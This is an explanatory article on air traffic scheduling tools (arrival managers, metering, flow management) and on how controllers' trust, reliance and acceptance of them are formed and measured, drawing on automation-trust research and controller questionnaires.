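# How Air Traffic Controllers and Planners Come to Trust or Reject Automated Scheduling Tools

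## Scheduling tools in air traffic and the people who use them

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and manages their flow through airspace and onto runways with limited capacity. People keep the aircraft apart using radar and radio, but much of the scheduling now starts with a computer's proposal for which aircraft lands first, how long a flight waits at its gate, or how many flights may enter a stretch of airspace in an hour. A scheduling tool is software that predicts traffic and recommends an order, times, routes or capacity limits to a person. Each recommendation is called an advisory, and the person who receives it may follow, change or ignore it.

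Scheduling tools are everyday equipment at air traffic facilities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, sets out the rules for the American metering tool in *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*. It tells facilities to use metering, the delivery of aircraft to a point at scheduled times, and to prefer it wherever feasible to the older practice of keeping a fixed number of miles between one aircraft and the next. Such a rule ensures that a facility will turn the tool on, but what each person then does with a landing time depends a good deal on their job.

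### Who decides what, and how far ahead

Controllers manage traffic in the present and over the next few minutes. An en-route controller handles a sector, which is a block of airspace between airports. An approach controller handles aircraft near an airport, and a tower controller handles the runways and taxiways. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists ensuring separation as the first duty for all of them.

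An en-route controller often works with a planning controller, whom the FAA calls the radar associate. The planning controller looks somewhat further ahead, agrees with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will cross the boundary, and uses software to plan the flow. This controller mostly arranges traffic and leaves the radio to the en-route controller, but their jobs overlap. The FAA lists separation among the duties of both, lets both initiate instructions, and holds the team as a whole responsible for the sector.

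An arrival sequencer decides the landing order. The ATM Master Plan's *System Requirements* call for sequence times to reach control centres up to 180–200 nautical miles from the busiest European airports, about half an hour's flying for a jet. In American approach facilities, "sequencer" is one of the everyday names for the coordinator, who resolves issues between sectors and tells controllers what they need to do to carry out the overall plan.

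Supervisors think in terms of the shift. Under the FAA's *Section 1. General*, which opens its traffic management chapter, a supervisor warns planners of anything likely to cause congestion and helps them choose a measure to address it. The supervisor then makes sure controllers carry it out, and keeps reviewing whether to extend, revise or cancel it. Complaints about a schedule therefore tend to go through the supervisor.

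Flow managers match the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace by delaying or rerouting flights hours in advance, a practice called flow management. In the United States, traffic management coordinators do this work in a facility's traffic management unit. A national Command Center oversees these units and handles about 5,000 aircraft in the busiest periods, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)*. The FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* gives the Command Center final authority over any measure between facilities, while each local unit remains free to adjust the flow within its own facility. This planning depends on the weather, and the FAA's *Traffic Management Overview* calls for confident predictions of the weather's effect on capacity two to eight hours ahead.

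EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental air navigation organisation, runs a centre for the whole of Europe as the Network Manager. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the centre's handbook on flow and capacity management, describes planning that starts seven days or more before the flights, becomes more detailed over the last six days, and ends with adjustments on the day itself. The centre and the local flow managers are supposed to agree. If they cannot, the local flow manager decides whether to respond to a shortage of capacity in their own area with a regulation, a restriction that gives individual flights later departure times. The Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several areas at once. A local flow manager in Europe can therefore decide to hold flights at distant airports, whereas in America the Command Center runs the equivalent programme.

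Flow managers and controllers are responsible for different things. If a flow manager misjudges, flights wait for no reason or a sector gets more traffic than it can handle. If a controller misjudges, two aircraft may come too close. Accordingly, the FAA does not give metering priority over separation or the procedural integrity of the sector, so a controller who gives up a scheduled time to keep aircraft apart is following the rules.

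### From prediction to response

A scheduling tool works in steps, and an error in one step carries into the next. It first estimates when each aircraft will reach some point, using the flight plan, the wind forecast and other data. In *Controller Support Tools for Schedule-Based Terminal-Area Operations*, Kupfer, Callantine and colleagues (2011) studied how controllers use such estimates. They simulated arrivals at Los Angeles in a human-in-the-loop test, in which people work simulated traffic with the tool in real time. Because wind is a main source of error in arrival times, they made the forecast wind 10 knots too strong in some runs and 10 knots too weak in others.

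Flow tools make the same kind of prediction for many more flights, including flights still on the ground. EUROCONTROL's software recalculates a flight's path when radar shows it more than a minute off its predicted time, more than 10 nautical miles off its route or, in cruise, more than 400 feet off its level. Pierre explains that if a flight inside radar coverage is not visible after its take-off time, the software moves that time five minutes later, up to three times, and suspends the flight after 17 minutes. Until then, a flow manager's forecast may include an aircraft that is still at its gate.

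A scheduling tool also has to work within limits. Every aircraft leaves a turbulent wake, so a lighter aircraft behind a heavy one needs extra room. Kupfer and colleagues' scheduler kept the minimum wake spacing and added a buffer of half a nautical mile, about 15 seconds at final approach speed. For a flow tool, the limit is usually a number of flights per hour. People supply many of these figures. In American metering, the facility in charge chooses and enters the settings, and European flow managers supply the traffic levels at which a sector needs attention. A schedule may therefore look foolish because someone entered a wrong number earlier, even though the tool calculated correctly.

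The software then needs an objective for choosing among the schedules that respect the limits. The simplest rule is first come, first served. A tool can instead look for the least total delay or the most landings per hour, but the search grows quickly because four aircraft can land in 24 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. Soykan (2016), in the dissertation *A Hybrid Tabu/Scatter Search Algorithm…*, argues that exact methods can handle real runways only after heavy simplification, and that most published models have little practical use because they leave out uncertainty. Soykan's own method tests schedules in a simulation with uncertain conditions, using data from Washington Dulles airport, and it improved on first come, first served without a loss of fairness between aircraft. Because it pursues both runway use and fairness, it produces a set of schedules with different trade-offs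 between the two, and somebody still has to choose one.

Arrival managers are scheduling tools that set the landing order and target times for an airport. They stop changing an aircraft's place in the schedule after a point called the freeze horizon, because controllers couldn't meet a schedule that changed with every new radar position. In the Los Angeles simulation, the freeze horizon was 20 minutes before the scheduled landing. The American tool can still recalculate frozen times when a planner changes its settings. Facilities call this "rippling", and the FAA requires planners to coordinate with the affected areas before they do it.

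What finally reaches the person is an advisory, and the same schedule can appear in quite different forms. Kupfer and colleagues tried three:

- A timeline showed each aircraft's estimated time next to its scheduled time, and a label on the radar display gave the difference in seconds.
- A "slot marker", a circle moving along the route, showed where the aircraft would be if it were on schedule. The controller's task was to get the aircraft into the circle.
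- A speed advisory went further and gave a speed that should remove the error, such as the controller might read out to the pilot. Timeline and circle stayed on the screen.

Retired approach controllers with 23 to 30 years' experience worked the five sectors for eighteen one-hour runs. With all three sets of tools, they kept to the schedule and maintained safe separation. They preferred the slot markers and found the speed advisories the least usable, although these gave the most complete advice. This may be partly because the algorithm's advice was sometimes counterintuitive or conflicted with what the controllers were trying to do. The group was small, and one simulation cannot show how active controllers would respond to the same tools over months.

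The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), written for the American system, places automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts alone. An arrival manager that recommends a single arrival sequence and leaves the controller to carry it out by radio is at level 4. The Council wanted uncertain and risky tasks to stay low on the scale. It contrasted handing an aircraft to the next controller, where little can go wrong, with sending an instruction to a pilot, who may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

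Controllers using a Level 4 tool do not always have full discretion. During metering, the FAA requires them to meet the tool's times to within a minute either way, and to coordinate with the supervisor, the planners and neighbouring sectors when they cannot. If the delay shown for an aircraft fluctuates too much, the rule allows controllers to go back to spacing by miles or minutes until it settles.

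### Arrival, departure, surface and flow tools

The common kinds of tool all follow this chain, but the details differ. ANS Performance's *AMAN*, a European glossary entry, describes an arrival manager as continuously calculating sequences and times from the landing rate and the required spacing. A departure tool finds a gap for a waiting flight in a moving stream of traffic. Surface tools manage the runway queue so that aircraft wait at the gate instead of in line on the taxiway. In the United States, the FAA's *Section 6. Trajectory-Based Operations (TBO)* lists three systems for time-based work. TBFM meters traffic and schedules departures into the metered stream, while the other two serve flow programmes and airport towers.

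| Tool | What it predicts | Main limit | Typical advisory | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival manager | When each aircraft will reach the runway or a point before it | Wake spacing, landing rate | Landing order, time to meet, sometimes a speed | Arrival sequencer, controllers |
| Departure tool | When a waiting flight would join the stream | Gaps between aircraft in the stream | Take-off time | Tower controller, traffic management coordinator |
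| Surface tool | When each flight would reach the runway queue | Departure rate of the runway | Time to leave the gate | Tower staff |
| Flow tool | How many flights will want an airport or sector, hour by hour | Capacity in flights per hour | Delay programme, departure times, reroute | Flow manager, command centre |

In a ground delay programme, a flow tool sets departure times for individual flights. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, each flight to a crowded airport receives an arrival slot, and its departure time is the slot time minus the estimated time en route. A flight with a 16:00 slot and 1 hour 50 minutes of flying should leave at 14:10. The pilot at the gate sees only the departure time, which may be based on a capacity forecast several hours old.

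### Four aircraft and one runway

A small example shows what a tool gains by changing the order, and at whose expense. Two heavy aircraft, H1 and H2, and two medium ones, M1 and M2, approach the same runway. With no other traffic H1 could land at 0 seconds, M1 at 30, H2 at 60 and M2 at 90. A medium aircraft behind a heavy one must land at least 150 seconds after it. For every other pair the gap is 75 seconds. (The values are invented, to keep the sums short.)

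| Aircraft | Could land at | First come, first served: lands at (delay) | Reordered: lands at (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| M1 | 30 | 150 (120) | 225 (195) |
| H2 | 60 | 225 (165) | 75 (15) |
| M2 | 90 | 375 (285) | 300 (210) |
| Total delay | | 570 | 420 |

If the aircraft land in order of arrival, a medium aircraft follows a heavy one twice, and each time requires a 150-second gap. The order H1, H2, M1, M2 puts the heavies together, so only one such gap is needed. Total delay falls from 570 to 420 seconds, and the last aircraft lands 75 seconds sooner.

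The saving is uneven. H2 gains 150 seconds and M2 gains 75, while M1 waits 75 seconds longer so that H2 can go first. Moving H2 ahead also creates work for the controller that the 420 figure does not include. H2 starts only 30 seconds behind M1, and if they are on the same route, the controller must slow M1 or send it on a longer path, bring H2 past, and keep the two apart throughout.

The total delay can be lower than 420 seconds. The order M1, M2, H1, H2 lands the aircraft at 30, 105, 180 and 255 seconds, with a total delay of 390 seconds, but H1, the first to arrive, waits three minutes while two others overtake it. A tool will recommend H1, H2, M1, M2 if it can move each aircraft by at most one place, but not if it has no such limit, so the "best schedule" depends on a choice somebody made when setting up the software.

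### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People who say that controllers "trust" a tool may mean any of three things. In the strict sense, trust is a person's expectation that the tool will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. For example, an arrival sequencer who has watched the tool judge heavy aircraft well all winter expects, before checking the radar, that H2 will make its time at 75 seconds. This expectation is a state of mind that exists whether or not the sequencer acts on it.

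Reliance is the act of following a tool's advice or letting it replace a check of one's own. A controller who thinks poorly of the tool might still slow M1 as advised because she has a busy radio frequency and no time to work out another order. Her reliance is then high even though her trust is low. A rule requiring her to meet the tool's times could produce the same behaviour.

Acceptance is willingness to have the tool and work with it. A single refusal is weak evidence of whether someone accepts a tool. A flow manager may have argued for buying the software, use it every day and object if the centre took it away, but still turn down a reroute because he knows that the sector it would send traffic through is short of staff.

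A person's trust in a scheduling tool needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the tool performs in the situation at hand. More trust is not always better, because a tool can perform well in steady weather and poorly when the wind shifts. Poor calibration can lead to disuse, which is rejecting advice that would have helped, or misuse, which is following advice that the person should have checked or refused.

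There are good reasons to want a computer's help with the four aircraft. The National Research Council listed projecting complicated flight paths in space and time, and using working memory for hard problems, among controllers' weak points. It also judged controllers better than automation at problems that call for creativity or for knowledge from outside the immediate problem, which a schedule may lack. Suppose the tool recommends H1, H2, M1, M2, but the controller lands the aircraft in order of arrival. The refusal is good judgement if the pilot of H2 has just reported a stronger headwind than forecast, or if there is no room to move M1 aside. It is disuse if the controller is following a habit of landing aircraft in that order, or remembers a bad sequence caused by a fault that engineers have since repaired. In either case H2 lands third, and the log records 150 seconds of delay that the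 tool's schedule would have avoided in theory.

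## How trust in a tool grows, falls and turns into use

A controller who still lands H2 third because of one bad sequence last winter is acting on an expectation. Researchers have studied since the 1980s how people form such expectations about machines. Much of the early work used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Automatic controllers could run parts of the plant, such as a pump, and the operator could leave each one on or take over by hand. Muir, Moray and Lee introduced faults into the simulation, then tracked operators' trust and their choice between automatic and manual control.

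In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See combined these experiments with research on trust between people. They treat trust as an attitude that comes between a person's beliefs about a tool and what they intend to do with it. Each step may not lead to the next. An arrival sequencer may believe that the tool's landing times are accurate and still feel uneasy about them, or may intend to follow the tool and run out of time to do so.

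### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the information people base their trust on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and has done, such as how accurate its predicted landing times have been this winter. Process is how the tool works and whether that method suits the situation. A sequencer who knows that an arrival manager gets its wind data from a forecast can guess that its landing times will be wrong when a front arrives early. Purpose is what the designers built the tool to do. A tool built to land as many aircraft as possible may be a poor guide on a quiet evening when everybody would rather save fuel.

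According to Lee and See, trust based on only one of these is fragile. After a bad hour, a sequencer who knows only the tool's record sees only that the record has worsened. Knowing that the wind caused the errors would give her a reason to use the tool again once the wind settles.

Muir expected trust in machines to grow as trust between people was thought to, with a person first finding the other predictable, then dependable, and finally having faith in them in new situations. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found roughly the opposite order, with faith important at the start. Lee and See's explanation is that participants had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates, dependability was the best predictor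 of trust throughout. Trust therefore seems unlikely to pass through fixed stages. A controller who has just been briefed on a new arrival manager knows its purpose but almost nothing about its performance, while a colleague who has watched it for a month without a briefing may know how it performs but little about its purpose.

Muir and Moray's participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it did not affect how well the plant ran. If controllers react the same way, an obviously wrong landing time on the screen will lower their trust in a scheduling tool even when nobody acts on the error, and a test that measures only delays and landings will not detect the drop.

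The National Research Council drew up a longer list of qualities that build trust in air traffic systems. It includes reliability, robustness (working in many different circumstances), familiar terms and procedures, and an explicit statement of what the system is about to do. The Council attached a warning to nearly every item. For example, a controller who understands part of a system may become overconfident about the rest, and a poorly designed system can be reliably harmful. More of each quality may therefore increase trust without improving judgement.

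### Trust against self-confidence

People can choose to do a job without a tool, so Lee and Moray measured their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) restates the rule from their 1994 work that people often do without automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

The evidence comes from four experiments in the pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992). In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it occurred. The second tested whether trust and self-confidence could account for people's choices over time. Together with each person's general leaning towards or away from automation, they accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the plant's three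 automatic controllers. In the third, the same pattern appeared with different faults, and in the fourth, people checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

Those percentages are high for a study of human behaviour, but some of the fit may simply reflect people carrying on with what they were already doing. The model was autoregressive, meaning that it used earlier values in a series to predict later ones, and Lee and See note that reliance has inertia. The participants could also choose freely between manual and automatic control. A controller under a metering rule often cannot, so her behaviour will follow her trust less closely.

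Comparing trust with self-confidence nevertheless explains why two controllers who think equally well of an arrival manager may use it differently. One with twenty-five years on the sector may ignore it while a newcomer follows it, and both may be right if the veteran really does produce better sequences. But self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Controllers qualify on particular sectors and work them for years, so they are nearly always in the position of the driver who knows the city.

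### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. The rule and all its numbers are an illustration, not measurements from controllers. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and after each schedule it moves part of the way towards the outcome:

new trust = old trust + a × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a good schedule and 0 for a bad one. The rate a is 0.1 after a good schedule and 0.4 after a bad one, so bad schedules carry more weight. A controller starts with trust of 0.50, and her self-confidence stays at 0.60. She uses the tool when her trust exceeds her self-confidence. At first she sits beside a colleague who is following the tool's schedules.

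| Schedule | Outcome | Trust afterwards | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | Watches her colleague |
| 1 | Good | 0.550 | Watches |
| 2 | Good | 0.595 | Watches |
| 3 | Good | 0.636 | Starts using the tool |
| 4 | Good | 0.672 | Keeps using it |
| 5 | Bad | 0.403 | Stops |

Four good schedules raise her trust from 0.50 to 0.67, and one bad schedule then lowers it to 0.40. Someone who looked only at her behaviour would see that she used the tool twice and then stopped, even though four of its five schedules were good.

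Experiments support the general shape of the rule, though not the particular rates. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists three regularities in how trust changes from one encounter to the next. Trust at any moment depends on trust just before it, failures change it more than successes do, and an average person's trust stabilises over many encounters with the same automation. Lee and See likewise conclude that people's trust reflects a system's worst behaviour more than its ordinary behaviour.

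The unequal rates have an effect that is easy to overlook. If the two rates were equal, and she went on seeing every result, her average trust would settle at the tool's success rate, and a tool that was right 80% of the time would earn 0.80. With rates of 0.1 and 0.4 the average settles where the expected gain from a good schedule equals the expected loss from a bad one. If p is the share of good schedules and T is trust, that is where

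0.1 × p × (1 − T) = 0.4 × (1 − p) × T

When the tool is right 80% of the time (p = 0.80), the controller's average trust in it is T = 0.50. Suppose 60% of her own sequences turn out well and her self-confidence accurately reflects this. The tool is clearly better than she is, but on average she trusts it less than she trusts herself, so she will often not use it. For her trust to average 0.60, the tool would have to be right six times in seven. This is one way a tool can do well in tests and still go unused. Her choice is not necessarily irrational, because one bad schedule at a busy hour may harm a controller more than several good ones help, and a plain success rate doesn't account for that.

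### Why disuse can last

After the fifth schedule, the controller needs four more good ones to bring her trust back above 0.60. If she no longer uses the tool, she may never see them. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. People are unlikely to use a system they distrust, and without using it they learn little about what it can do, so their trust has no chance to grow.

The strength of the loop between trust and use depends on what the automation does. When a tool only highlights information, people can compare it with the raw data whether or not they rely on it. When a tool operates a pump, they can observe its performance only by letting it run. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment did not fully recover after the automation improved. A scheduling tool falls between the two. The recommended order stays on the screen, so the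 controller can judge whether it looks sensible. But once she has landed H2 third, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had landed second. The speeds she gave the other aircraft also changed their arrival times, so those times no longer test the tool's original predictions.

The loop also turns small differences between people into large ones. A colleague who saw the same five schedules but had self-confidence of 0.70 would never have started using the tool, since trust peaked at 0.67. First impressions also matter. If the bad schedule comes first, trust falls to 0.30, and four good ones then raise it to 0.54. The formula by itself gives recent events the most weight, so the effect of the bad start would fade in time, but in real people it seems to last. Lee and See report that low reliability at the beginning leads to lower trust and reliance even after reliability improves.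 They think the loop may be responsible, because a person who gives up on the tool early does not see it improve.

In at least one case, air traffic controllers' distrust of automation went away. According to the National Research Council, many controllers at first distrusted automatic handoffs, in which a computer passes responsibility for an aircraft to the next sector, but accepted them as they came to appreciate the saving in workload. The Council considers this sort of distrust, which comes from wanting to do things in the usual way, fairly easy to address through briefing and training. It considers distrust that follows experience with unreliable automation harder to address. One reason is that a controller who stopped using a tool after it failed would have to set aside what she learned from the failure, whereas a controller with no information about the tool can simply learn from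 the briefing.

The loop can also increase trust. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation less as they trusted it more. Trust can therefore keep growing while people miss occasional faults, which may lead to the inattention that researchers call complacency.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) discuss misuse and disuse together, and name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for the effect on the people who work with it, so that their job becomes whatever is left over. Introducing an arrival manager could be abuse if the tool chose the landing order and left the controller only the exceptions, the late changes and the explanations to pilots.

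Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which qualifies the trust models. A manager who finds that controllers are ignoring a scheduling tool may conclude that the controllers need to trust it more, when the problem began with the decision about what to automate. Parasuraman and Riley also warn that it is hard to predict who will use a given tool, because individuals differ widely and because trust, workload and risk affect one another.

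### What a single score leaves out

The worked example uses one number for the controller's trust in the whole tool, which is convenient but probably wrong. Besides calibration, Lee and See look at the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a tool's capability. Suppose a tool's schedules are good 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time during thunderstorms, but a flow manager's trust falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. His trust may be about right on average, but its resolution is poor, so he will rely on the tool too much during thunderstorms, when planning is difficult.

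Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a tool or a particular moment. A controller whose trust has high functional specificity can trust a tool's landing order and distrust its speed advisories. The retired controllers in the Los Angeles simulation made a similar distinction when they preferred the slot markers to the speeds, although they were rating usability, not trust. When a controller's trust has high temporal specificity, it drops as a weather front passes and recovers afterwards.

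It remains uncertain how specific people's trust is. In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. If the same held in air traffic, bad speed advisories would damage trust in the same arrival manager's landing order but not in the flow tool. Training may make a difference. Lee and See cite work by Masalonis with decision aids for air traffic controllers, in which training about when an aid was more or less reliable led to more appropriate trust.

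Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers on experiments with automated systems and divided trust into three different kinds. Dispositional trust comes from a person's personality, background and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task and the person's workload. Learned trust comes from experience of the system and from what the person knew before first using it. The update rule covers only part of learned trust. The starting value of 0.50 has to come from disposition and from what the controller has already heard, and a sudden rise in traffic may change her trust without any new evidence about the tool. Pak considers this framework the most detailed on whether trust depends on the field in which people use a technology, a question that anyone applying results from a pasteurisation plant to an approach room must consider.

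Average trust can hide how much a controller's trust depends on conditions. Suppose her trust in an arrival manager is 0.9 in steady wind and 0.3 in shifting wind, and the wind is steady 60% of the time. Her average trust is 0.66. If her confidence in sequencing aircraft herself is 0.60, the average implies that she will always use the tool. But she will use it only in steady wind and sequence the aircraft herself when the wind shifts, which may be the best policy available. A supervisor who saw only the average might attribute her refusals to inconsistency.

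A single rating also doesn't show whether trust is rising, falling or steady. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* notes that two people can have the same trust at one moment and still differ in how their trust changes. One controller at 0.60 may be recovering from a failure while another has been at 0.60 for a year. Questionnaires usually measure trust at only one or a few moments. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) links the level of trust to behaviour, both the chance that a supervisor will intervene in the short term and reliance over the long term. For example, a flow manager intervenes when he overrides one reroute, while his reliance has changed if he stops opening the reroute window.

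### Trust contours in two British operations rooms

Controllers' own accounts fit the idea of trust as many local judgements better than the idea of trust as a single score. For the ethnography *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions with 12 controllers that lasted about an hour on average. The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership that includes the air navigation company NATS and is developing AI agents for air traffic control, but the researchers studied tools that controllers already use.

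The tool that controllers discussed in most detail looks for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that may come too close. It is not a scheduling tool, but it also predicts flight paths and leaves the decision to a person. One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill was in weeding out the false ones. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and knew roughly where it tended to be wrong: "I've been caught out here before." The paper does not name the tools, so the two may have had different ones in mind, and both figures are impressions, not measurements. Neither controller had rejected the tool, and both had learned where to be careful with it.

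Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern a set of trust contours, by analogy with the lines on a map. Trust is high in some regions of a tool's behaviour and low in others, and controllers rely on knowing which region they are in. On this account, a bad schedule need not lower trust in the whole tool, because it may only show controllers one region where the tool is unreliable. Laboratory findings partly support this. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A known weakness may therefore damage trust less than a smaller error that could occur anywhere.

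In a second paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield list several ways controllers find a tool's weak spots without the risk of relying on it. Controllers remember unusual cases when they or their colleagues found that a tool needed checking, and they draw on what they know about how it works. When in doubt, they question it further and compare it with their other tools, and they are trained never to decide on the basis of tools alone. Such comparisons weaken the cycle that sustains disuse, because they give controllers evidence about a tool while they still rely on something else. This probably works better for a predicted conflict than for a landing order, because a second tool can show whether two flight paths cross but not how a sequence that nobody flew would have turned out.

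Controllers have to trust colleagues as well as tools. The 2026 paper describes controllers who use more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with colleagues whose style they know well, and who work more formally with somebody new. They can still count on a newcomer to have passed the training and checks required of every controller. A new scheduling tool similarly has official approval but no track record with the controllers who will use it, so they may well treat it with the same caution.

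A study of twelve controllers can show that a way of working exists, but not how common it is, even in Britain. The published papers do not compare the controllers' contours with records of when the tools were right, so a controller may be confidently avoiding a weak spot that engineers removed years ago. Observation also cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or rules, whereas an experiment can. The pasteurisation studies did control the faults and measure people's choices, but their participants had no colleagues working beside them.

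Colleagues influence how much controllers trust a tool. British controllers work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern, and members of a watch pass on tips about what a tool is good for and when to ignore it. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that different watches use the same equipment in different ways. Trust in a scheduling tool may therefore differ between watches in the same room, and a newcomer can pick up her watch's opinion before forming her own. These opinions can be too favourable or too critical. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Similarly, controllers who have heard about a bad sequence last winter can keep avoiding an arrival manager long after engineers have repaired the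 fault, and some of them may never have seen it fail.

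## How trust and acceptance are measured

A researcher could see from a log of the arrival manager's use that these controllers avoid it, but would have to ask them to learn that some are acting on a rumour. Researchers therefore measure trust and acceptance mostly with questionnaires, and reliance by recording what people do.

### The Jian scale and NASA's version

One of the standard questionnaires for trust in automation came from a study of words related to trust. For *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues took 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires, and had seven graduate students of English or linguistics judge which ones related to trust. Another 120 people at the university rated a revised list, and 30 more people compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers grouped words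 with similar meanings and wrote twelve statements from the groups. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

When people rated how strongly words suggested trust and distrust in machines, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and need only one scale. The correlation shows that words which suggest trust rarely suggest distrust, but a person could still feel some of each about the same tool. The participants were also not rating a tool they had used. Jian and colleagues wrote that the scale still needed validation and proposed testing whether people rely on a system less and rate it lower as it gets worse.

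In January 2013, NASA's Ames Research Center used the scale in a simulation with four retired controllers, described in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013). The controllers metered arrivals to Atlanta and aimed to deliver each aircraft within 20 seconds of its scheduled time. Over twelve 55-minute runs, the researchers varied the errors in the wind forecast and in predicted aircraft performance. After each run, the controllers rated eight statements, seven from the original twelve and a new one about feeling comfortable. The researchers left out the statements that used the words "deceptive" and "underhanded".

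Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to different items vary together, was 0.923 out of a possible 1 for the eight statements. This suggests that the statements measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show that they measure trust, since a general liking for the tool could produce the same result.

The scores also changed little from run to run. Of the six combinations of errors, only one clearly affected the favourable statements. Hunt takes this to mean that the scale measures a lasting attitude. Mercer, Hunt and Martin (2014) cover this study and a second one later that year in *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment*. They likewise wanted a scale that would not react strongly to temporary errors. Jian and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite test, so steady scores can count for or against the scale. They could also come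 from tired people ticking the same boxes after every run.

NASA told the controllers to give their "current thoughts about the automation", which could mean their opinion of the tool in general or of how it performed in the last hour. A sequencer who thinks highly of an arrival manager might answer those two questions very differently after a bad wind forecast.

### EUROCONTROL's index and the controllers who objected to it

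Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, thought the Jian scale's wording was emotional and could put people off a tool. For EUROCONTROL, they developed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), named after the agency's SHAPE project on automation. Before a day of simulation, controllers mark their overall trust in the system on a line from 0 to 100%. At the end of the day, they mark it again and rate the tool from −5 to +5 on seven qualities, including its reliability, its accuracy and how well they understand it. They also rate their trust in their colleagues, the pilots, the simulator and themselves.

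Four controllers tried the first version of the trust questionnaire in November 2000, and twenty tried the next version in December. The twenty objected to the idea behind it. They saw trust as a yes-or-no matter, so a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them, but they thought confidence came in degrees. When the researchers asked them about these two statements separately, 78% agreed with each.

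Goillau and colleagues point out that this contradicts most of the earlier research, which came from industrial process control. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because if a controller uses a tool only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence, her trust can vary by degrees even though she either uses the tool or does not. The psychologist Neville Moray, who commented on the index, suggested something similar.

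Just over half of the controllers also said they needed a minimum level of trust before using a tool, and that this required the tool to be at least 99.95% reliable. Yet the British controllers Procter and Rouncefield interviewed were using conflict tools that they thought were wrong far more often than this standard allows. Moray recommended asking people how many failures they had met in the past month, to find out whether such figures came from experience or wishful thinking.

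Goillau and colleagues then proposed a version with a yes-or-no question about trust and a separate scale for confidence. They dropped a question about faith in the tool in unknown situations, which controllers considered irrelevant to their work, and added one about whether the tool was useful. They gave each tool its own sheet because people asked about a whole system may rate it by its least trusted part. EUROCONTROL revised the index again in 2007. In the 2000 trials, nobody compared the scores with behaviour. The first trial had too few controllers, and in the second the simulator had technical faults, which lowered trust in the tools along with everything else.

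### The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale

A controller can trust a tool's predictions and still not want to work with it, so acceptance needs its own measure. NASA made the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) for the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool, which recommends runways and landing orders to approach controllers. NASA based the scale on the Cooper-Harper scale, which pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles (Lee, Kerns and Bone, *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)*, 2001). Controllers consider whether the system is controllable, tolerable, satisfactory and desirable, then rate it from 1 (unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). An 8 means the system is acceptable and controllers need to do very little to make up for its "mildly unpleasant deficiencies".

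In a six-month field trial at Dallas/Fort Worth, controllers gave 166 ratings, averaging 7.8. They gave higher ratings when they agreed with the tool's runway advisories and lower ones when they thought its sequence numbers were often wrong. This is some evidence that the scale measures what it should, although the ratings and the judgments about the tool's accuracy are both the controllers' own opinions.

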